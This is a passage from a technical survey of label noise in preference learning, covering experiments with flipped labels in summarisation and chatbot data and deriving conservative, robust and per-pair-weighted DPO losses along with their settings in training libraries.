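- Stochastic noise prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))/\gamma\big)$, where $r^*$ is the gold score, so most errors fall on close pairs. A larger γ gives more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each summary's gold score and prefers the summary with the higher total. It imitates an inaccurate reward model.

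When γ is 1, stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For Reddit summaries, a γ of 0.9 gave 20% noise and a γ of 1.25 gave 25%. If the gold scores are on the right scale, annotators who behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would contradict the gold model on a little over 20% of the Reddit pairs and nearly 30% of the dialogue pairs, without making any careless errors.

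Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points could lower it by 20 to 30. The abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper mentions only the 30-point drop, which applies to data that are already close to random. In the Reddit data, probably 17 to 28% of labels go against majority opinion, so the smaller effect is the relevant one.

This curve resembles the data requirement in the table above, which rises gently up to 20% noise and very steeply after 40%. The trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but at 50% it lost more often than it won. With unlimited data, random labels would have left the policy unchanged, with a win rate of 50%, so the lower win rate must come from fitting accidental patterns in a finite set of labels.

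At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't, but none of their three types includes a shared bias. Gaussian noise most resembles the errors of real reward models, which also misjudge individual summaries. But a real reward model's errors, unlike independent random ones, tend to follow features such as length, which a policy can learn to exploit.

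The similar results for random and stochastic noise also limit what the gradient weights can predict. If the initial pull of a flipped pair determined the damage, errors spread over all pairs should do more harm than errors concentrated on close ones. Wu found the opposite on dialogue. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. One possible reason is that the model's judgement has support from many other pairs in clear cases but from few in close ones. The test also swapped every pair in the chosen group, so its errors were systematic, unlike those of careless annotators.

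Gao and colleagues tried two standard forms of regularisation, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. They raised β in DPO, which holds the policy closer to the reference policy. This generally didn't help, and sometimes made the results for summaries worse. Margin shrinkage partly explains this, because noisy labels already keep the policy closer to the reference than clean ones would. They also increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this did significant harm. Filtering out uncertain pairs worked better than regularisation against two of the three kinds of noise.

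In this experiment, "no noise" means full agreement with the gold model. Gao and colleagues trained that model on human comparisons, so it may have inherited biases that the annotators shared. The gold model also judged the results, so both training and the final test would count any bias in its scores as an improvement. The results show how well a policy follows the gold model's scores when some labels contradict them, but they can't reveal errors in those scores.

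### A small difference in label quality

Lee and colleagues ran the only test here in which people judged policies trained on labels of different quality. They trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt PaLM 2 was given when it labelled the training data. Its labels agreed with confident human choices 76.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 78.0% with detailed instructions and reasoning. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

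If the human annotators were wrong on 10 to 17% of these pairs and the errors were independent, a 1.9-point difference in agreement means the error rate of the better labels was only 2 to 3 points lower. A lead of 59 to 41 is large for such a small improvement. The two policies won 63% and 67% of comparisons against the supervised starting model, a gap closer to what the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest.

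Two other findings from the same project make it doubtful that the number of errors caused the difference. The reward model trained on the plain-prompt labels predicted held-out human choices better (77.9% compared with 74.2%), yet it led to the worse policy. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, but a policy trained on them beat the supervised model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for a policy trained on the largest model's labels. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and after the length correction both policies won 59% of comparisons.

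A 15-point drop in agreement therefore had little measurable effect, while a 2-point gain seemed to have a large one. The better prompt may have removed a particularly harmful kind of error, or the two policies may have differed by chance. Lee and colleagues warn that comparing two policies can't settle the question.

### Newer models and the labels already in use

Experiments with newer training methods and larger models, mostly on chatbot responses, also show modest drops in performance at moderate noise levels. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tests SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. SimPO's average win rate on two chatbot benchmarks fell from 24.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 23.1% with 20% flipped.

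*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels that record the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, when a quarter of the labels were replaced at random, and 0.757 when half were. The share of labels replaced is higher than the share flipped, because a random replacement can match the original. For two-way labels it matches half the time, so replacing 50% of them reverses only about 25%.

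At a true flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, so an ordinary reward model should learn nothing from them. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that its Bradley-Terry model did fall to chance. The paper's own method kept some ability to rank responses, which must have come from earlier training, as the paper also suggests.

All these experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. A few studies change the suspicious labels in the original data instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates how strongly each pair supports its recorded label. The 20% of pairs with the weakest support significantly lowered the reward model's performance on test data, and reversing their labels improved it.

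*RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar test to the Reddit summaries. The researchers reversed the 20% of labels that a trained model contradicted and ran DPO on both versions of the data. The win rate over the supervised model rose from 59.4% with the original labels to 60.2% with the corrected set. On chatbot dialogue, where they reversed 25% of the labels, it rose from 51.0% to 55.7%.

If nine in ten of the disputed Reddit labels had been clear mistakes, reversing them all would have cut the noise rate by 16 points and probably produced a gain larger than 0.8 points. The small gain fits better with the disputed labels being almost evenly split between right and wrong, or with many of the summaries being about equally good.

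## Label smoothing and robust DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both adjust the DPO loss for wrong labels using one extra parameter, an assumed flip rate ε. cDPO limits the margins so that the model never assigns full probability to a label that may be wrong, while rDPO enlarges them to undo the shrinkage that random flips cause.

Both methods assume random label flips at a known rate ε, below 50% and the same for every pair. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives both losses from this assumption. Below, $h$ is again the margin in favour of the recorded winner, and $\ell(h) = \log(1+e^{-h})$ is the ordinary DPO loss.

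### Conservative DPO

Allowing for flips, a model with margin $h$ gives the recorded label a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)$. The standard statistical approach would be to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, the exact noisy likelihood. cDPO minimises an upper bound on it instead:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)\big] \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h).$$

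The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper.

The same formula is also a case of label smoothing, an older technique that sets the training target for the recorded answer slightly below 1. In effect, the model sees every pair twice, once as recorded with weight 1 − ε and once reversed with weight ε. The slope of the loss is

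$$\frac{d}{dh}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)\big] = \sigma(h) - (1-\varepsilon),$$

which is zero at

$$h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a flip rate of 10% this margin is 2.2, and for 17% it is 1.6. Training raises smaller margins and lowers larger ones. Under ordinary DPO, no finite margin minimizes the loss on a single pair.

cDPO doesn't correct the flips already in the data. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels for a pair favours summary A, DPO's predicted preference for A settles at $q$, while cDPO's settles at $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$, which is closer to one half. Random flips change a preference by the same formula, so on average smoothing acts like a second round of flips. In the earlier example, where flips at a rate of 17% reduce a preference of 0.9 to 0.76, cDPO would learn 0.67.

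The argument for cDPO therefore depends on the data being limited. When a model sees one label per pair and can memorise it, the cap on the margin stops the model from becoming very confident because of that one label. Smoothing also leaves the order of the two summaries unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues note that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained reward models with the same loss and got better results on noisy data than with the ordinary loss.

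### Robust DPO

rDPO uses a loss $L$ whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the clean winner. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, in which case the loss is $L(m)$, and otherwise the loss is $L(-m)$. The condition must also hold with the two summaries swapped, which gives two equations:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m) = \ell(m),$$
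$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(-m) + \varepsilon\,L(m) = \ell(-m).$$

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes $L(-m)$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, the result is

$$L(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This is the rDPO loss, with $h$ in place of $m$ for a recorded pair. Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari constructed corrected losses this way for ordinary two-class problems in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and the rDPO paper adapts the idea to preferences. The correction also works for a reward model, with $h$ as the difference between the two scores.

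With enough labels, the exact noisy likelihood also recovers the clean preference, because its predicted share of recorded labels matches the actual share $q$ only when $\sigma(m)$ equals that preference. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased because its average over flips differs from the clean loss, but the bias doesn't move the minimum. Unlike the cDPO and rDPO losses, the exact loss has an upper bound of −log ε, about 2.3 for a flip rate of 10%, which limits the effect of a single wrong label.

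### A difference of one linear term

The two losses are easier to compare after a small rearrangement. Since $1 + e^{h} = e^{h}(1 + e^{-h})$, taking logarithms gives

$$\ell(-h) = \ell(h) + h.$$

Substituting this into both losses gives

$$\text{cDPO} = \ell(h) + \varepsilon h, \qquad \text{rDPO} = \ell(h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,h.$$

cDPO adds a cost for every unit of margin, and rDPO subtracts one. The pull of a pair on training, meaning the size of its push towards the recorded winner, is $\sigma(-h)$ under DPO. cDPO lowers it by ε and rDPO raises it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whatever the margin.

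If the flip rate is 10% and the model favours the better summary by a margin of 2, a correct label has $h = 2$ and a flipped one has $h = -2$.

| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with a correct label | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Loss with a flipped label | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.38 |
| Pull of a correct label | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Pull of a flipped label | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Average pull towards the better summary | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

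The last row weights correct labels by 90% and flipped labels by 10%. The result for rDPO is 0.12, the same pull that DPO would have on clean labels. The result for cDPO is negative because the margin settles at 1.5 when flips and smoothing are both at 10%, so a margin of 2 is too large.

rDPO increases the pull of a wrong label, which seems an odd way to handle noise. But it increases the pull of correct labels by the same amount, and there are nine times as many of them. cDPO lowers both pulls, and in this example a flipped pair ends up with about 41 times the pull of a correct one, compared with 7 times under DPO and 4 times under rDPO. Smoothing therefore doesn't reduce the relative influence of wrong labels on pairs that the model already judges correctly.

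At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradients of the three losses differ only in size. The pull on each pair is 0.5 under DPO, 0.4 under cDPO and 0.625 under rDPO. AdamW, the default optimiser in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so a short run in which margins stay small should give almost the same model with any of the three losses.

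### Margins without a limit

Unlike DPO's loss, rDPO's loss on a single pair has no lower bound. As $h$ grows, $\ell(h)$ approaches zero, but the linear term keeps decreasing. The magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to $h$ never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 for a flip rate of 10%.

Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the margin of one pair, starting from zero and taking many small steps. When the step sizes add up to 100, the margin is 4.6 under DPO, 2.2 under cDPO and 14.5 under rDPO. When they add up to 1,000, the margins are 6.9, 2.2 and 127, respectively. A model that can fit every pair separately could keep lowering the rDPO loss forever by increasing the margin in favor of every training label, including the wrong ones.

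Only contradictory labels on similar pairs hold the margins back. Suppose a group of similar pairs shares one margin, and a share $f$ of their labels goes against the rest. The predicted preference under rDPO then settles at

$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon - f}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

If $f$ is no larger than ε, this is 1 or more, and the margin grows without limit. When labels are flipped at random at a rate of 10% in groups of ten pairs whose clean labels all agree, about 74% of the groups contain at most one wrong label, and rDPO has no finite optimum for these. With two wrong labels in ten, the margin settles at 1.9 under rDPO, 1.4 under DPO and 1.0 under cDPO.

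The drift penalty β can't supply the missing limit because it only rescales the margin. Developers have to restrain training in other ways, such as a single pass over the data, weight decay or early stopping based on held-out pairs. Hugging Face's library currently defaults to three passes and no weight decay, which makes it easy for rDPO to overfit. A falling training loss doesn't reliably show improvement, since it can keep falling below zero while the model memorises errors.

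The length of training also matters for ordinary losses. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses models after a finite number of training steps instead of at convergence. It shows how performance on new data declines as the noise rate rises, for a family of losses that includes DPO.

Flips also make the rDPO loss vary more from pair to pair. At a margin of $m$, a correct and a flipped label give losses that differ by $m/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the standard deviation is

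$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|.$$

This is 0.38 times the margin at a flip rate of 10%, 0.57 times at 17% and 2.4 times at 40%. For DPO the corresponding factors are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.49. Chowdhury and colleagues give a bound on the variance that doesn't grow this way, but it applies to the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division doesn't change which policy minimises the loss, but it shrinks the signal along with the scatter.

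### IPO's target margin

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives every pair a finite target. Its loss is $(h - \tfrac12)^2$, so a single pair settles at a margin of 0.5, the same as under cDPO with ε at 38%. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, IPO settles at a margin of $q - \tfrac12$. Randomly flipping labels with probability ε therefore multiplies every margin by exactly 1 − 2ε, whereas under DPO this holds only for small margins.

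Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction extends to IPO. Working it out gives

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(h-\tfrac12)^2 - \varepsilon(h+\tfrac12)^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Robust IPO is thus ordinary IPO with a higher target, 0.625 instead of 0.5 for a flip rate of 10%. Lowering β has the same effect on the best policy. Unlike the rDPO loss, this loss still has a minimum, but because it is squared, its gradient grows in magnitude with the distance from the target. With a target of 0.5, the gradient with respect to $h$ is −5 for a flipped pair at $h = -2$ and 3 for a correct pair at $h = 2$.

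### What the guarantee covers

For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The shortfall is the difference in average true reward between the two. With $n$ pairs and $d$ trainable parameters, it is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here κ is small if samples from the starting policy cover the relevant features well, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of margins. This slope is 0.25 if all margins are close to zero, but only 0.018 if they can reach 4.

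Label noise affects the bound only through the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.5 at 17% and 5 at 40%. To match the bound for noise-free labels, a project needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as in the earlier estimate for DPO.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Flips are random and equally likely for all pairs, and the developer knows the flip rate.
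- Clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy is log-linear, which for a language model roughly means training only the last layer on top of fixed features.
- Parameters, features and rewards are all bounded.
- The starting policy's samples vary along every feature direction, and so do the sampled pairs.

If the sampled pairs don't cover some direction, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. For a full neural network, part of the bound doesn't shrink with more data. A network with billions of parameters also has a $d$ far above the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report, so the bound gives no useful number for a typical summarisation policy.

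Chowdhury and colleagues compare the bound for rDPO on noisy labels with the bound for DPO on clean ones. They don't prove that DPO or cDPO must do worse on the same noisy labels. They also assume bounded parameters, which rules out the runaway margins that practitioners have to prevent in real training.

### Film reviews and chatbot answers

The rDPO paper tests the method on two tasks, neither of which is summarisation. In one, GPT-2 Large should write a positive film review, given the first 20 tokens. For each opening, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled four continuations, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model. They kept only pairs whose gold scores differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training, and reversed each training label with a probability of 40%.

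The table gives the mean gold score of the generated reviews. SLiC is similar to DPO but uses a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair's margin reaches 1. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a separate reward model. "Conservative PPO" and "robust PPO" train that reward model with the smoothed and the corrected loss, respectively.

| Method | Clean labels | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
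| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | | 0.83 |
| IPO | | 0.82 |
| SLiC | | 0.90 |
| rDPO | | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Conservative PPO | | 0.87 |
| Robust PPO | | 0.94 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels and held its score of 0.99 at every checkpoint from 200 to 1,000 steps. DPO on noisy labels scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards. A swing of that size is larger than the final gap between DPO and cDPO, so that gap may not mean much. The error margins in the paper show how much individual reviews vary, which doesn't indicate how much the results would change with another training run.

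Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that smoothing can't mitigate the noise, and they report similar observations for the PPO methods. However, their PPO results are more favourable to smoothing, since conservative PPO beat ordinary PPO by 0.09. The smoothed loss helped when used to train a separate reward model, but did slightly worse than the ordinary loss when used to train the policy directly.

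The task suits rDPO unusually well. The flips met its assumptions exactly, and removing close pairs left only pairs with a clear winner. The score also measures only sentiment, with no penalty for drift from the starting model, so larger margins can only help. If all clean labels agree and 40% are flipped, DPO's margin settles at 0.41 and cDPO's at 0.08, while rDPO's has no limit. Lowering β would let the DPO policy move further from its starting point, so tuning β separately for each method may remove some of rDPO's lead. In summarisation, large margins are riskier because a policy that drifts too far can exploit errors in the reward.

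The other test used human comparisons of chatbot answers from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, with no added noise. Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO with ε set to 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. They then used 10% for cDPO. Another language model compared the policies' answers with the answers annotators had preferred, and the paper reports how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate.

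For GPT-2 Large the improvement was 22.2% with DPO, 18.3% with cDPO and 24.3% with rDPO. For Llama-2-7B it was 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. rDPO improved most and cDPO least for both models, although the models had different judges. The results have no error bars, and the chosen ε may have favoured rDPO because no one tuned it for cDPO. Still, this is better evidence for real annotation than the film reviews, because the errors in these labels came from people and were not deliberately made random.

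### How much smoothing is best

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, justify smoothing without assuming that any labels are flipped. In their model, each label is an honest vote drawn from annotators' true preferences. If a share $p$ of annotators would prefer A, the ideal training target for the pair is $p$, but a single vote gives a target of 0 or 1. The gradient from one vote is therefore correct only on average, unless annotators are unanimous.

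Smoothing by an amount α replaces these targets with α and 1 − α. At α = 0 the gradient has no bias, and at α = 0.5 it has no variance because the vote no longer matters. Minimising the expected squared error of a single pair's gradient gives the best compromise,

$$\alpha = 2p(1-p).$$

This is also the probability that two annotators disagree about the pair. It is zero for a unanimous pair and 50% for an evenly divided one. If all pairs must share one value, and their gradients are of similar size, the best choice is the average disagreement rate, which is 28% for the Reddit training data.

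That figure is too high for real training, since variance averages out over many pairs and bias doesn't. If $n$ pairs with the same $p$ pull on the same parameters, the best value becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{2p(1-p)}{n(1-2p)^2 + 4p(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 0.83, the best amount is 28% for one pair, 6% for ten and 1% for 64. Different pairs never have identical gradients, so the best amount for a real batch would be above 1%. Huang, Sharma and Mao acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches.

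Confidence-aware label smoothing adjusts α during training. It groups pairs by how confident the model is about the winner and calculates the share of pairs in each group whose recorded label contradicts the model. That share, capped below 50%, becomes the α for new pairs in the group. A starting value keeps the early estimates stable, and the calculation needs no extra runs of the model.

With unlimited data, the predicted preference for the more popular summary converges to $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the rate at which two annotators agree about the pair. A true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.82, the same as with fixed 10% smoothing. A preference of 0.7 becomes 0.58, whereas fixed smoothing would give 0.66. The method therefore makes the model deliberately cautious by shrinking close preferences more than clear ones.

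In simulations with known preferences, Huang, Sharma and Mao compared fixed formulas for α with ordinary training. Setting α to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ gave the lowest average error on test data, while $2p(1-p)$ gave results that varied less. They also trained chatbots with 7 and 15 billion parameters. Answers from confidence-aware smoothing won more often than they lost against those from the DPO baseline, both when GPT-4 was the judge and when a separate reward model was. These tests added no wrong labels, so they support adaptive smoothing in general but provide little evidence about whether it resists flipped labels.

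### Choosing the flip rate

A wrong value of ε has very different consequences for the two losses. Suppose again that 90% of clean labels favour A and that the real flip rate is 17%. With unlimited labels, the predicted preferences and margins would be:

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76 (margin 1.17) | 0.76 (margin 1.17) |
| 10% | 0.71 (margin 0.90) | 0.83 (margin 1.59) |
| 17% | 0.67 (margin 0.73) | 0.90 (margin 2.20) |
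| 20% | 0.66 (margin 0.66) | 0.94 (margin 2.75) |
| 25% | 0.63 (margin 0.54) | No finite margin |

If the assumed flip rate ε is too low, rDPO's margin falls between DPO's and the correct one. If ε is too high, the model becomes overconfident, and once ε exceeds the share of recorded labels in the minority (here 23.6%), the margin grows without bound. cDPO's margin changes gradually at every assumed rate, so an overestimate only shrinks it further. A low value is therefore safer for rDPO when the flip rate is uncertain.

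For the Reddit comparisons, the 17% estimate is probably too high because it counts divided votes on close pairs as flips. The earlier mixture of flips and coin tosses gave about 13%, and the true rate of errors unrelated to how close a pair is could be much lower.

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning ε on validation data. The validation labels contain flips too, but random flips don't change the ranking of models by accuracy. Flips move accuracy towards 50% by the same formula that applies to preferences, so two models with clean accuracies of 80% and 75% would score 69.8% and 66.5% at a flip rate of 17%, and 56% and 55% at 40%. With 2,000 validation pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point, so a 40% flip rate would hide the difference.

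With enough data, both losses change the size of the margins but not their sign, so every reasonable ε would give the same accuracy. Differences in practice come from limited data and the course of training. The ε of 10% that worked best on the chatbot data, also the lowest value tested, is therefore a useful setting for that training run and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

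Comparing validation losses doesn't solve the problem, because a given model's rDPO loss falls as the assumed ε rises, as long as its average margin on the recorded labels is positive. Scoring all candidates with the ordinary DPO loss avoids this, but in the example above it would favour the uncorrected model, whose prediction of 0.76 has an average loss of 0.55 on noisy labels, compared with 0.62 for the correct prediction of 0.90.

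A more reliable approach is to train a few policies with different values of ε and have people compare their summaries, or to check the reward models against a small set of carefully labelled pairs. β should also be chosen separately for each loss, since both methods mostly rescale what DPO learns when margins are small.

Neither rDPO nor cDPO corrects a bias that annotators share. In the earlier example, annotators favored longer summaries, which gave the worse summary 57% of the votes. With ε at 17%, rDPO would raise the predicted preference for that summary to 61% and cDPO would lower it to 55%, so both would still rank it first.

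### Settings in training libraries

The `label_smoothing` setting can mean either cDPO or rDPO, depending on the software. In PyTorch's torchtune library, it gives exactly the cDPO loss, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* shows. The default is 0, which gives ordinary DPO, and the file has no option for rDPO.

According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, `label_smoothing` gives cDPO with the default loss and rDPO with `loss_type="robust"`. The current documentation describes the setting only for rDPO and for EXO, an unrelated method. It no longer mentions cDPO, so developers with an old configuration may want to check whether the value still affects the default loss.

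For rDPO, Hugging Face requires a flip rate of at least 0 and below 0.5, and gives 0.1 as typical. The default is again 0, so selecting the robust loss without setting a flip rate gives ordinary DPO. The same configuration also contains `label_smoothing_factor`, a separate setting with a similar name. Copying 0.1 from torchtune into TRL's robust loss would enlarge the margins instead of restraining them.

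## Losses that treat some pairs as more doubtful than others

Conservative and robust DPO assume the same flip rate for every pair, but people make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. The OpenAI researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest Reddit pairs and 80% of the easiest, which under the flip model corresponds to error rates of 23% and 11%. A single flip rate of 17% would be too low for the hard pairs and too high for the easy ones.

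Several newer losses give each pair its own weight, based on an estimate of how doubtful its label is. Most pairs have only one vote, so the estimate usually can't come from disagreement between annotators. It can come instead from the model's margins during training, features of the pair such as length, the annotator's record, or a separate score. As before, $h$ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner, and a pair's pull towards that winner is $\sigma(-h)$ under ordinary DPO.

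### Doubt estimated from the margin

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish low-quality texts from pairs recorded the wrong way round. They argue that a well-chosen β already gives DPO some protection against low-quality texts. For reversed pairs they propose Dr. DPO, which replaces the ordinary average of the losses with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(h)/\beta'}\big].$$

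Since $e^{-\ell(h)} = \sigma(h)$, the pull of a pair becomes

$$\frac{\sigma(h)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(h)^{1/\beta'}\big]}\;\sigma(-h).$$

The fraction is large when the model already assigns the label a high probability and small when it assigns a low one. The constant β′, which is separate from the drift penalty β, controls how much the weights differ. Very large values of β′ give ordinary DPO, and the recommended default is 1.

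Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with two pairs whose DPO losses are 0.1 and 1.0, where the pair with the higher loss has a flipped label. With β′ at 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect on training. At the default β′ of 1, the weights would be 1.42 and 0.58, which reduces the flipped pair's influence much less.

Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the worst case by giving more weight to examples with a high loss. Dr. DPO instead gives these examples less weight. Its formula selects a reweighting, close to the original data, on which the model's loss is low. Wu and colleagues describe this as a worst case, but the calculation is optimistic because it treats labels to which the model assigns a low probability as probable mistakes.

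With β′ at 1, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. If 60% of the votes on a pair favour summary A, that average is highest when the model predicts A with certainty. For β′ above 1 and a share $q$ of the labels favouring A, the margin settles at

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A β′ of 2 therefore doubles the margins that DPO would learn. In the earlier example, random flips shrink a margin of 2.20 to 1.17, and doubling would raise it to 2.35. This is close to the clean margin of 2.20 by coincidence, since the loss contains no estimate of the flip rate.

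ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(h) + \alpha\,\sigma(-h)\big].$$

The pull is then

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(h)\big].$$

Most of their experiments use α = 14. The pull is then close to 1 when the model is undecided and falls to about 0.25 for labels that the model contradicts very strongly.

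The added term, $\sigma(-h)$, is 1 minus the probability of the recorded label, so minimising it alone gives the same result as Dr. DPO with β′ at 1. The small share of ordinary DPO in ROPO's loss keeps the margins finite but still large. A real 60 to 40 split of opinion, with no flipped labels, becomes a predicted preference of about 88%. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because its "softer" preferences might help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

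The ROPO paper also proves that the DPO loss is poor at exposing flipped labels before training has finished. With 30% of labels flipped and clean preferences of 60%, the model's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a correct one. For the term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss, being within 50 points is enough. In a test on the Reddit comparisons with Llama-2-7B, about 34% of the pairs in the top fifth by DPO loss were flipped, compared with 60% in the top fifth by ROPO loss.

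In the May 2024 version of the paper, ROPO is a whole procedure that alternates between training with this loss and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each discarded pair, it samples new outputs from the model, builds candidate pairs in which one of the two original texts is preferred to a new one, and adds the candidate with the lowest loss to the data. In papers that use ROPO as a baseline, the name may refer only to the loss. *When Human Preferences Flip*, for example, cites the work under another title and groups it with methods that change the loss.

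### A flip rate for each pair or annotator

*When Human Preferences Flip* also introduces a method of its own, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). It uses the exact noisy likelihood, which conservative DPO only bounds, but gives each pair $i$ its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-h)\big].$$

A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two texts, their log-probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. For each of these it uses the average over the two texts and the absolute difference between them, so the predicted flip rate doesn't depend on which text comes first. The pull is

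$$\sigma(-h)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(h)}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(h)+\varepsilon_i}.$$

When $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, this loss is ordinary DPO. At 50% it favours neither summary, and above 50% it favours the recorded loser. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 70% has the same effect as the reversed pair with a flip rate of 30%.

This symmetry makes the flip rate hard to learn. If 90% of clean labels favour A and 20% are flipped, the recorded votes look the same as if 10% favour A and 80% are flipped. FA-DPO therefore depends on the policy already being roughly right.

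Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability for each annotator instead. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the flip rate of annotator $k$. The method first calculates the probability $w$ that a label is correct, given the annotator and the current margin. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = h + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_k}{\varepsilon_k}.$$

The last term is the annotator's weight in the Dawid-Skene model. The policy thus acts as one more annotator, with its margin as the weight of its vote. If an annotator is wrong 10% of the time, then under the formula a label is more likely wrong than right when the policy favors the other summary by a margin of more than 2.2.

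RE-PO then minimises $w\,\ell(h) + (1-w)\,\ell(-h)$ and sets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels, using a moving average in practice. At the start of training, $h$ is zero and $w$ is $1-\varepsilon_k$, so the loss begins as label smoothing with a separate amount for each annotator.

The pull on a pair is $w - \sigma(h)$. Substituting the formula for $w$ gives the same pull as FA-DPO, with $\varepsilon_k$ in place of $\varepsilon_i$, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate the flip rate.

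For any annotator with a flip rate below 50%, $w$ is larger than $\sigma(h)$, so the update from a doubtful label shrinks but never changes direction. The formula therefore doesn't support Cao and colleagues' claim that the update reverses towards the true preference when $w$ approaches zero.

RE-PO provably recovers each annotator's true reliability if the policy's predictions already match the clean preferences, but in real training the policy has to learn those preferences from the same doubtful labels. The method also requires a record of who labelled each pair, which the Reddit release includes but many preference datasets don't. Like the Dawid-Skene model, RE-PO rates annotators as unreliable if they don't share the majority's bias.

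### Doubt estimated from an outside score

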